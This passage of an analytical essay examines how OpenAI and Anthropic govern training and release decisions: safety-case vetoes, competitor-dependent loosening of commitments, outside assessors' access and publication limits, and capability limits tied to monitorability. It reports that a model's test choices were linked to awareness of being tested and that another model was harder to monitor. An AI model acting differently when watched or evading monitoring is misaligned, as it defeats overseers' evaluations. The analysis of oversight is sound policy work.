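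The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says that OpenAI's guidelines cover this type of training, not deployment. They recommend tracking how often a model recognises tests and setting limits that would block a run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any one of them could veto the run. So if they agree on the probabilities, the manager who puts the loss ratio highest decides. The veto makes a reckless run less likely, but all the reviewers work for the company and see much the same evidence, so they could easily make the same mistake.

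In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage, from isolated environments during research to monitoring after release. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring stronger evidence during training slows its releases.

### When competitors don't wait

Anthropic and OpenAI both make the decision to deploy depend partly on other developers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

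This argument has some logic. If a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, delaying one more system prevents less harm, so the loss ratio falls. But the argument provides no evidence about whether the system is safe, and a developer that relies on it should say that the threshold has changed. If every developer reasons this way, each company's release becomes a reason for the next company to lower its standard.

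Version 3 relies on published risk reports, in which Anthropic combines test results with evidence about training, much as a safety case would. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and the company's later measurements linked some of the model's choices in tests to awareness of being tested. Clean alignment tests alone would therefore have been a weak basis for releasing it.

### Who can check the decision?

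On 16 November, more than ten weeks after Astra's release began, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may receive unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will examine the quality of the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

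thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessments are short, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects what readers can judge. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It does plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence release decisions.

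Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common limits on the capabilities of AI systems. Under the proposal, which the Greek outlet InfoCom reported on 1 December, developers, including OpenAI, would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards each time a system was about to pass a limit. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. For the first limit, the company suggests criteria based on whether people can still monitor the system. OpenAI itself says Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it, so such criteria might have counted against its release.
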